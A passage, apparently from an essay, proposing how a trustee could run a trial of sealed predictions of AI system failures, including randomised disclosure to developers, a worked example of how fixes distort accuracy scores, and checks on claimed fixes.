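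If a developer reads an entry and fixes the fault, a correct prediction can look like a false alarm. Keeping every list sealed avoids this, but it would be wrong to hide a serious danger for two years to protect an experiment. The trustee could release urgent entries immediately and leave them out of the comparison. The trustee could group the remaining entries by the failure they describe, send a random half of the groups to the developers, and keep the rest sealed.

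This would measure the effect of the warnings as well as their accuracy. Suppose 50 of the 500 sealed predicted failures occur within two years, but only 20 of the 500 disclosed to developers do. The warnings probably prevented about 30 failures. Scoring only the disclosed half would put the teams' accuracy at 4 per cent, when 10 per cent is closer to the truth.

The trial should count prompting action as a benefit but not as a hit, since even a story as implausible as *The Cobra Event* can prompt action. It should record separately which entries led to a new test, a delayed release or a change in design, with documents to show the connection. If a developer says it fixed a fault because of an entry, engineers can often check whether the danger was real by running the old version of the system in isolation to see whether it fails as the entry predicted.
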